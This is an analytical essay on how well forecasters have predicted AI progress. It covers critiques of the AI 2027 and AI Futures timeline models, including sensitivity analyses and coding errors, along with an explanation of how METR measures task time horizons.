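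In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, both more than double the record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that METR measured a new model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

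Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and sits on the panel, reviewed these and other forecasts in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's, but he still underestimated progress on benchmarks.

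| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Part of the jump to 94% on FrontierMath may have come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Before the update, a system that solved a problem correctly would have lost the mark if the official answer was wrong. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. But the best score had passed Todd's forecast of 32% by the end of 2025,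 before any of the corrections, so his forecast was too low either way.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged the growth of low scores. When a score is rising by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to see only a two-point gain and expect another two points.

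Todd chose which forecasts to review, and he was arguing that people had underestimated AI. But he also reports his failures and the cases that didn't support his argument. Three of his five formal forecasts were within his stated range. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

### The famous mathematics problem

AI researchers made the largest error. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed them on when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

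On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is one of the Millennium problems. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof came 28 years before the researchers' median forecast and less than two years after they had answered.

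The researchers put half of their probability before 2054. Spread evenly over the 30 years, that would have given about a 3% chance to the first two years. AI Impacts also asked about dozens of other milestones, and people naturally pick out the forecast that looks worst. Even so, this was the third time in two years, after the olympiad and FrontierMath, that AI had done much better at mathematics than most forecasters expected.

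Other forecasters had given earlier dates for similar events:

- In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.
- Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".
- The 17 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035.

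If we take the proof as settling the first two, the panel's forecast has a Brier score of 0.16 and Todd's has a score of 0.865. Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same question. The panel had thirteen more years in which to be right, so its better score doesn't show that it understood AI better.

The proof doesn't settle the Metaculus question, which requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided the early part of the work. Although a computer has checked the proof, anyone grading the forecast by its official rules will have to wait.

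### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders have often named dates that were too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, checks prominent predictions against what happened. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and marked four of the five as missed. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

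The fourth forecast came from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than they did within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

The site counts one success in five, but it looks for the "loudest" claims, which are usually bold. It also scores probabilities as simple hits or misses. It credits its one hit, the olympiad gold medal, to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had disagreed with the researcher Paul Christiano about it. Yudkowsky had given the event a chance of at least 16% and Christiano had given 8%, so Yudkowsky was closer, but he hadn't predicted that it would happen. Hinton's forecast was about how well machines would read scans, and the advice he drew from it was certainly bad, but the site graded him on how many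 radiologists had jobs.

Todd thinks the leaders' recent errors have been small. In his view, someone who had assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, is a good example. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him expecting AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, a few months after Schmidt's deadline, AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

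Todd's rule would have failed badly for self-driving cars. A reader commenting on Todd's 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, pointed out that Musk had said almost every year since 2015 that full autonomy was about a year away. No fixed correction can make a forecast accurate if it stays the same distance ahead for ten years, so it is worth looking up what a leader said about the same milestone three or four years ago.

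Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated public alarm. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

These successes were fairly easy to achieve, because GDP and employment usually change slowly and a forecaster who always predicted "no change" would have been right too. Forecasts for 2030 will be a harder test. For a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Tetlock and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public about the American economy in that year. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI but annual growth of only 2.5%, compared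 with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts. If AI does advance that far, the growth rate will show whether they were right about how slowly an economy responds.

### What past errors imply for the next forecast

These examples are closely related, because better language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY and also helped to win the olympiad medal. They are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests that forecasters underestimate how fast AI will progress and that every published date should be moved earlier.

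Suppose the superforecasters' probabilities for the tournament's four AI outcomes were right. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000, too small for bad luck to be a plausible explanation. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, the same as for the olympiad outcome alone. The true figure is somewhere in between. The four outcomes are still good evidence that the superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, but they are much closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

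Accurate benchmark forecasts may also be weak evidence that someone's AGI forecast is right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI suggests one reason why a year of test results can't resolve the disagreement about AGI timelines. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about what high scores mean. A system could pass every test that Erdil expects it to pass without changing his view of when AGI will arrive.

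Similarly, the tournament participants' accuracy on settled questions had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw to humanity by 2100. Before the results were known, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that feedback on long-term questions comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Good calibration in other fields doesn't remove this problem. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that a study of about a million settled questions found forecasting platforms generally well calibrated across 12 subjects, but systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

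The older predictions about AGI itself erred in the opposite direction. Simon and Newell expected progress in mathematics decades too early, while AI researchers in 2024 expected it decades too late. A forecaster in 2024 who corrected for the errors of the 1960s would have been even more wrong.

Forecasters also learn. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. In 2026 the superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave about a 40% chance by 2047. The two groups had different members and used different definitions, but those differences alone can't explain such a large change. The newer forecasts therefore already include some correction for underestimating the pace of AI progress, and a reader who moves them earlier again may be correcting the same mistake twice. But the correction was incomplete,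 since actual progress had nearly overtaken the panel's spring 2026 time-horizon forecast before the survey closed.

For benchmark scores, revenue and other measurable quantities over the next year or two, it is reasonable to trust the recent trend more than a panel that expects it to slow down. For AGI dates, past errors mainly justify more uncertainty, including more weight on early dates than the panels give, but a planner can't work out from them how many years to subtract from a panel's forecast.

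### Who makes forecasts, and why

Company leaders profit when investors and recruits believe that powerful AI is close, and they lose little if it hasn't arrived by the date they predicted. Academics have almost the opposite incentive, because predicting a breakthrough too early is more embarrassing than predicting it too late, a mistake many of their colleagues will also have made. People who campaign about the dangers of AI get more attention if the danger seems near, and professional sceptics get more if it doesn't. Tournament forecasters have less at stake in any particular answer, especially if the organisers pay them for accuracy.

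A forecaster's stake in the outcome is a reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. According to Todd, the company leaders, who had the most to gain from optimism, were closer to the truth in 2025 and 2026 than the superforecasters, who had the least to gain. One likely reason is that the leaders had seen their companies' unreleased models. Publishing an inconvenient change of mind is one sign of a forecaster's good faith. In 2025, for example, Kokotajlo moved his predicted dates later, even though his name was on a scenario with 2027 in its title.

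Self-selection is harder to detect. People who think AGI could arrive soon have a strong reason to work on it, while those who think it is a century away will probably choose another career, so a survey of people who work on AGI will find short timelines even if the evidence is weak. AI Impacts reanalyzed Armstrong and Sotala's data in 2015 and found that researchers working specifically on AGI seemed more optimistic than other AI researchers. It also found that people who had published predictions gave earlier dates than similar people who had answered surveys.

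The tournament's superforecasters were a selected group too, since they had earned the title mostly by forecasting short-term political questions. A comment on Todd's 2025 article gives this as a reason to discount their AI dates, along with their very wrong forecasts of computing power.

Selection doesn't show which group is right. If AGI really is close, the people who noticed first would also have been the first to join the field. But agreement on a date among a hundred researchers at AI companies is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent forecasters, since many of the researchers are there partly because they already believed something like it.

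Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. However, outsiders usually can't see the unreleased models or internal measurements that make insiders' forecasts better. In its November 2026 study of Anthropic, METR tried to combine independence with inside access, though redactions kept other forecasters from checking much of the evidence.

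## Examining a quantitative timeline model

Outsiders can rarely check a company's internal measurements, but they can take a published model apart. A quantitative timeline model is a calculation that starts with what AI can do today and ends with a date. Most models have four kinds of ingredient:

- measured inputs, such as the longest task that today's best AI completes reliably
- an assumed curve for how that measurement will grow
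- a threshold, which is the value at which the forecaster thinks the milestone will have arrived
- judgement calls, where the forecaster had little or no data and chose a number

A reader who has sorted the numbers this way can run a sensitivity analysis, changing them one at a time to see how far the forecast date moves. For a simple model, this takes only a spreadsheet. The analysis shows which numbers are worth arguing about. If doubling a number moves the date by a few weeks, an error in that number hardly matters.

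### The model behind AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, described the model behind the dates in *AI 2027*. Their milestone was the superhuman coder, which they defined strictly. An AI company would have to be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it had human research engineers, using only 5% of its computing power, and each agent would have to finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

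The simpler of their two methods extended METR's measurements of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. These were its main numbers:

| Ingredient | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | METR's measurement of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9 | A compromise between METR's 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024 |
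| Curve | Steady doubling, or each doubling 10% shorter or longer than the last | Judgement |
| Threshold | Lifland: 10 years. Jurkovic: 1.5 months | Judgement |
| Time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | Judgement, informed by past price falls |

A computer ran the calculation many times, drawing most of the numbers at random from ranges the authors chose. The program also shortened the wait to account for AI speeding up AI research in the meantime.

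Lifland and Jurkovic agreed about nearly everything except the threshold. Lifland's was 80 times as long as Jurkovic's in working hours, yet both got a median of 2027. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique that explains why the difference in thresholds had so little effect on the median.

### When the target hardly matters

Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the second takes 0.9*T*, the third 0.81*T*, and so on. Adding up all the doublings there could ever be gives

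*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = *T* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*.

So infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first one. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all of them together take 45 months. An AI that follows this curve from March 2025 passes every time horizon, including a trillion years, by December 2028.

The first *n* doublings take 10*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The table compares this curve with steady doubling, using 2,000 working hours to a year and leaving out the other adjustments:

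| Target | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 million years | 32.9 | 148 months | 44 months |

Lifland's higher target adds more than two years to the forecast with steady doubling, but only eight months on the accelerating curve. On that curve, raising the target from ten years to a million years adds only seven more months.

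The starting time horizon matters just as little. A Reddit user reran the team's program with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035 because some runs used slower curves. A forecast should change more than that when it assumes today's AI can do almost nothing.

The answer on this curve depends mainly on the first doubling time and the 10%. With Lifland's ten-year target, changing the 10% to 5% raises the answer from 37 months to 51, and changing it to 15% lowers it to 28. The answer is proportional to the first doubling time, so the model's range of 2.5 to 9 months for that number gives answers from 21 to 74 months.

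The model varied the doubling time between runs but fixed the 10%, so its published ranges left out one of the largest sources of uncertainty. Lifland let the percentage vary in a May 2025 update. With this and some other changes, his median from the simple method moved from 2027 to 2029.

None of this proves the accelerating curve wrong. As titotal acknowledged, a curve that eventually goes to infinity can still be a good approximation for a few years. But a forecaster who uses one needs a strong reason to prefer it to the alternatives, and titotal thought the reasons here were weak.

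One reason was that METR's doubling time had recently become shorter. That could mean continuous acceleration, a switch to a faster steady rate, or a one-off gain by companies. Another reason was that people seem to need fewer new skills to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. This is plausible, but it wasn't based on measurements, and it doesn't justify choosing 10% in particular.

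The authors also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them. This supports the opposite conclusion, because a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is. If a company released an old model seven months after finishing it and a new one after only one month, it finished the two models six months further apart than their release dates suggest. The authors agreed to remove the argument.

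The data can't determine the shape of the curve either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

### Where the code differed from the write-up

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It started with the date when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. The authors then added time for each remaining difference between those tasks and real work. Lifland's additions included three months for handling large codebases, six for working without ready-made tests, and 5.5 for anything the authors had missed.

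The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to the best RE-Bench scores, and the curve predicted success in 2026. But titotal found that the program didn't contain this curve. Instead, the program drew the date from a range that each forecaster had entered, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The write-up listed these ranges, but a reader could easily have assumed that the curve produced the result.

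The fitted curve also needed a guess about the highest score AI would ever reach. The forecasters chose about 2.0, when the best AI scored roughly 0.6 and the target was 1.5. When titotal fitted the curve without that guess, it levelled off almost immediately and never reached the target. The forecasters reasonably answered that a ceiling of about 0.5 had to be wrong, because existing solutions already scored 1.0. Still, their ceiling came from judgement rather than the data, because very little can be inferred from early scores on an S-shaped curve about where it will level off.

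The model's formula for how much AI speeds up research also had a problem. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a coding error that probably explains much of the mismatch. They had meant to grow only the part of the speed-up above 1x, which can never fall below zero, but the program grew the whole multiplier, which falls below 1x when run backwards. In their example, the multiplier halfway to a superhuman coder should have been 1.87 but came out as 3.06. The error moved the median by about nine months.

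Finding mistakes like these requires reading the program, because even a detailed summary would not show them. The AI Futures Project deserves credit for publishing the program.

Another critic, in *comments on ai 2027*, objected to listing gaps at all, because people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires and tend to discover new gaps after AI has closed the listed ones. A reply on the same page argued that it had been more obvious that earlier benchmarks fell far short of what real coding takes. The forecasters allowed 5.5 months for missed gaps, but it is hard to see how anyone could check that figure.

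### The authors' reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal and offered a $500 reward for finding the mistakes. They also apologised for a widely shared graph of rising time horizons. Scott Alexander had presented it as *AI 2027*'s prediction, but the model hadn't produced it.

They did not accept the main conclusion. They thought nobody can forecast AGI from data alone, because the data leave out too many important factors, which a modeller has to estimate. They also thought that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks would probably be much easier for AI than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, which would make some acceleration likely eventually. They reported that even with this acceleration removed entirely, the updated model still gives more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. They called the model the least bad one available and challenged others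 to build a better one.

They are right that judgement is unavoidable, but a reader should then treat the model as a statement of its authors' judgement. Someone who already knows that Lifland expects superhuman coders around 2030 gets no independent evidence when his model gives a similar date. The modelling did influence the authors' opinions to some extent, since Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 largely because of it. It also let titotal find specific errors, which would have been impossible if the authors had just announced a date.

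### Biological anchors and takeoff models

Earlier forecasters faced the same difficulty. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs and asked when computers would match it. In 1988 he predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. Cotra then projected when a company could afford that much, given growth in spending, falling prices and better algorithms. Tom Davidson's later takeoff model added a feedback loop in which AI does a growing share of research tasks, which brings AGI closer. With Davidson's settings, the model projects AGI in 2040.

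Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these models with what happened. Both were close on spending and the price of computing, so they roughly predicted the data centre boom. But they assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold gain in efficiency.

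Cotra warned that this part of the report was based on "very little research". A sensitivity analysis helps with this problem by showing where more research would change the answer most. Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when newer data replace the old assumptions.

### The AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the *AI 2027* model with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model still extrapolated the time horizon, but it allowed for changes in the growth of computing power and of the research workforce. It also separated coding skill from "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results.

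The model has three stages. AI first automates coding, which lets a company run its experiments faster. AI then improves in research taste until it matches the best human researcher, at which point it is a Superhuman AI Researcher. After that, good ideas become harder to find, but the AI also gets better at finding them. If it improves quickly enough, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. Otherwise the acceleration fades until the company gets more computing power.

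With median settings, the old model put the superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the new one put full coding automation in 2032. The team attributed more of the change to better modelling, especially of how AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, than to events in the world. So the same people, looking at much the same evidence, moved their model's date by three to five years. A model's range of dates comes from varying the numbers inside it, so it can't account for the chance that the team will rebuild the model six months later.

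Lifland tried to allow for this by moving his own forecast to mid-2032, later than the median of late 2030 that the model gave with his settings. His main reasons were that the model might contain unknown mistakes and that AI might run short of training data. A similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model had looked wise in hindsight. However, unknown mistakes can also make a model's forecasts too late, and within a year Lifland thought that an even harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

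### The uplift model of August 2026

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues turned to coding uplift because the time horizon required for an Automated Coder was so uncertain. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. The simple version of their new model uses three numbers, which Kokotajlo estimated as a current uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x when the Automated Coder arrives, and a doubling time of five months.

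The quantity that doubles is the uplift minus one. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves the part that AI contributes. It has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change | Doublings | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
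| Uplift now is 1.04x | 8.89 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift now is 4x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

This model is much sounder than the *AI 2027* model because its forecast depends little on the chosen threshold. Even if the Automated Coder required an uplift of 100x, it would arrive only a year later in the model. The date also depends sensibly on the starting point, since weaker AI today means a later date.

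The main weakness is that nobody knows the present uplift well. Kokotajlo took 1.04x, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest believable value, though the study's researchers thought its results were probably too low. At the high end, Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4x in April. The forecast dates for the Automated Coder under these two figures are two and a half years apart.

The doubling time has a similar problem. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the part contributed by AI grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newest model had been ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

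Kokotajlo put uplift at 2x four months after staff had said 4x, so he clearly doubted the level they reported. But he used the same surveys for the trend. This is reasonable if staff exaggerate AI's contribution by the same proportion every time. If they exaggerate more as their enthusiasm grows, the true doubling time is longer than the surveys suggest.

Kokotajlo's overall median in August was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation. Lifland's was January 2030, and their co-author Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. Their ranges differed even more. Kokotajlo was 90% sure that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. The three shared a model and most of their evidence, so the gap shows how much a model's answer can depend on the person choosing the settings.

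### Three methods, one set of judges

The team also estimated how capable an Automated Coder must be in two other ways, using the time horizon and revenue. They related revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The leading company's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The team extended this relationship to the revenue they guessed a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder.

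With Kokotajlo's numbers, all three methods gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the numbers without working out the results in his head, and he became somewhat more confident when the methods agreed.

The agreement deserves only a little weight. Kokotajlo chose the threshold for all three methods, and someone who already expects the Automated Coder around 2028 may find a threshold plausible partly because it fits that expectation. The team acknowledged that they might have done this without noticing, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift numbers. The methods also share most of their calculation. Each one estimates only the capability an Automated Coder requires, and the same program then works out when AI will reach it. If that program is too optimistic about the supply of computing power, all three dates will be too early.

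Agreement would be stronger evidence if people with different expectations chose the thresholds. For example, Lifland could choose the time-horizon threshold and a sceptic the revenue threshold, each before seeing any dates. If the resulting dates still agreed, a shared opinion would be a less likely explanation.

Kokotajlo also compared actual progress with the story in *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This at least checks the team's earlier predictions against events, but the team graded its own predictions, and the result depends on which measures they average. By August the overall figure was anywhere between 70% and 90%.

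### Later, then earlier

The project's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (Lifland); intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
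| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

Some of the changes in this table reflect different milestones or a clarified assumption rather than new evidence or a change of mind. The superhuman coder is a somewhat harder milestone than the Automated Coder, and the Superhuman AI Researcher is harder than either. In August the team also clarified that their forecasts assumed AI would advance as fast as technically feasible. Their earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for government action and other slowdowns, but some of the authors had assumed there would be none.

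The reasons for the changes are more informative than the dates. The large change in December 2025 came mainly from rebuilding the model, while in April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues were responding mostly to developments in AI. They cited the new time-horizon results and the growing popularity of coding agents. Anthropic's coding agent, for instance, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They also gave some weight to the fact that researchers at AI companies were repeating their short forecasts in private as well as in public.

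A forecaster who never moves a number is ignoring the evidence, so revisions are nothing to be embarrassed about. But nobody should be able to predict which way the next revision will go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance by 2030 and is waiting for the results of an important study. Alarming results would raise the chance to 70% and reassuring results would lower it to 20%. These numbers are consistent only if the forecaster thinks that alarming results are 40% likely:

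0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%.

If the forecaster thinks alarming results are 60% likely, the average is 50%, so the forecast should already be 50%. If they wait for the study before making a change they already expect to make, everyone has a worse forecast in the meantime.

The rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date. It doesn't hold exactly for median dates, which move later as time passes without the milestone being reached.

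The project moved its dates earlier three times in a row in 2026. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of a problem. A much longer run would suggest that the team was responding too slowly to new information.

Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters should have made most of their November revisions months earlier, because the AI companies had already been describing how fast their internal research was going. Tadepalli thinks people revised too quickly after METR's report and calls their reactions "suspiciously asymmetric". A forecaster can guard against both mistakes by listing, before a result comes out, which findings would move the forecast earlier and which would move it later. The list should include at least one finding that would move it later.

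### A surprise of less than 4%

The November revision followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Critics dispute how much of the acceleration came from AI.

In August, even the project's most aggressive forecast, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7x by November 2026. The estimate also put reality about five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Yet in August the team had found that reality was behind the story, with a closely related measure, the uplift in AI software research, among the furthest behind.

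Events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25, so the surprise doesn't prove that the model was broken. But it should lower a reader's trust considerably. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone was 80% confident in the model before the report. They gave the other 20% to the possibility that it was missing something important, in which case an acceleration this large would have had a 40% chance. If the estimate is correct, their confidence in the model should fall to

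(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 29%.

If they think the estimate is only 50% likely to be correct, their confidence should fall to about 58%. METR itself would not have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3x, so measurement error could explain some of the apparent failure.

The team looked for what had gone wrong, considering both the model's settings and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion. In the meantime they used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher:

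| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, assuming steady doubling | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a 1.7x acceleration in November | February 2027 |

The last method is the most questionable. The team ran the model many times and discarded every run that didn't match the new estimate. This is a standard way to update a model, and it works well when the model is basically right and only its settings were off. But the team had to discard more than 96% of the runs, even with Kokotajlo's settings, and the remaining runs reached a 1.7x acceleration through unusual combinations of settings. If the real cause was something the model leaves out, those runs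 matched the estimate by accident, and their forecasts of what happens next mean little.

The date also changed when the team added the requirement that AI had been speeding up progress by 1.2x in May. The median became later because the acceleration had grown more slowly in the runs that met this requirement.

The team's own forecast, that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, was more cautious than the filtered model. The other methods support it to some extent, but most of them rely on information about the same company over the same few months, so they don't confirm it independently. A reader deciding how far to trust the November forecast should therefore spend less time on the model than on the evidence that Anthropic's research has accelerated.

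## Reading the measures of AI progress

Evidence about the pace of AI progress comes mainly from test results, but also from figures on the resources that go into AI and the discoveries it has helped people make. Forecasters rely most on METR's time horizon, which measures an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they generally get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. For tasks without a reliable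 human time, METR mostly relies on expert estimates.

The AI attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The chance is 80% when (*t*/*h*)^*β* equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1, and a sixteenth if *β* is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon of 16 hours could therefore have 80% horizons of four hours and one hour.

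An AI with a two-hour horizon may always solve some two-hour tasks and always fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster, so it isn't the time an AI can work unattended.

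### The doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend:

| Period | Doubling time, old test | Doubling time, new test |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old results for the earliest models) |
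| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The fast trend has continued. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

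That is near the top of what one well-informed forecaster expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

### From 16 hours to a working month

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The test had too few long tasks to measure horizons beyond 16 hours reliably.

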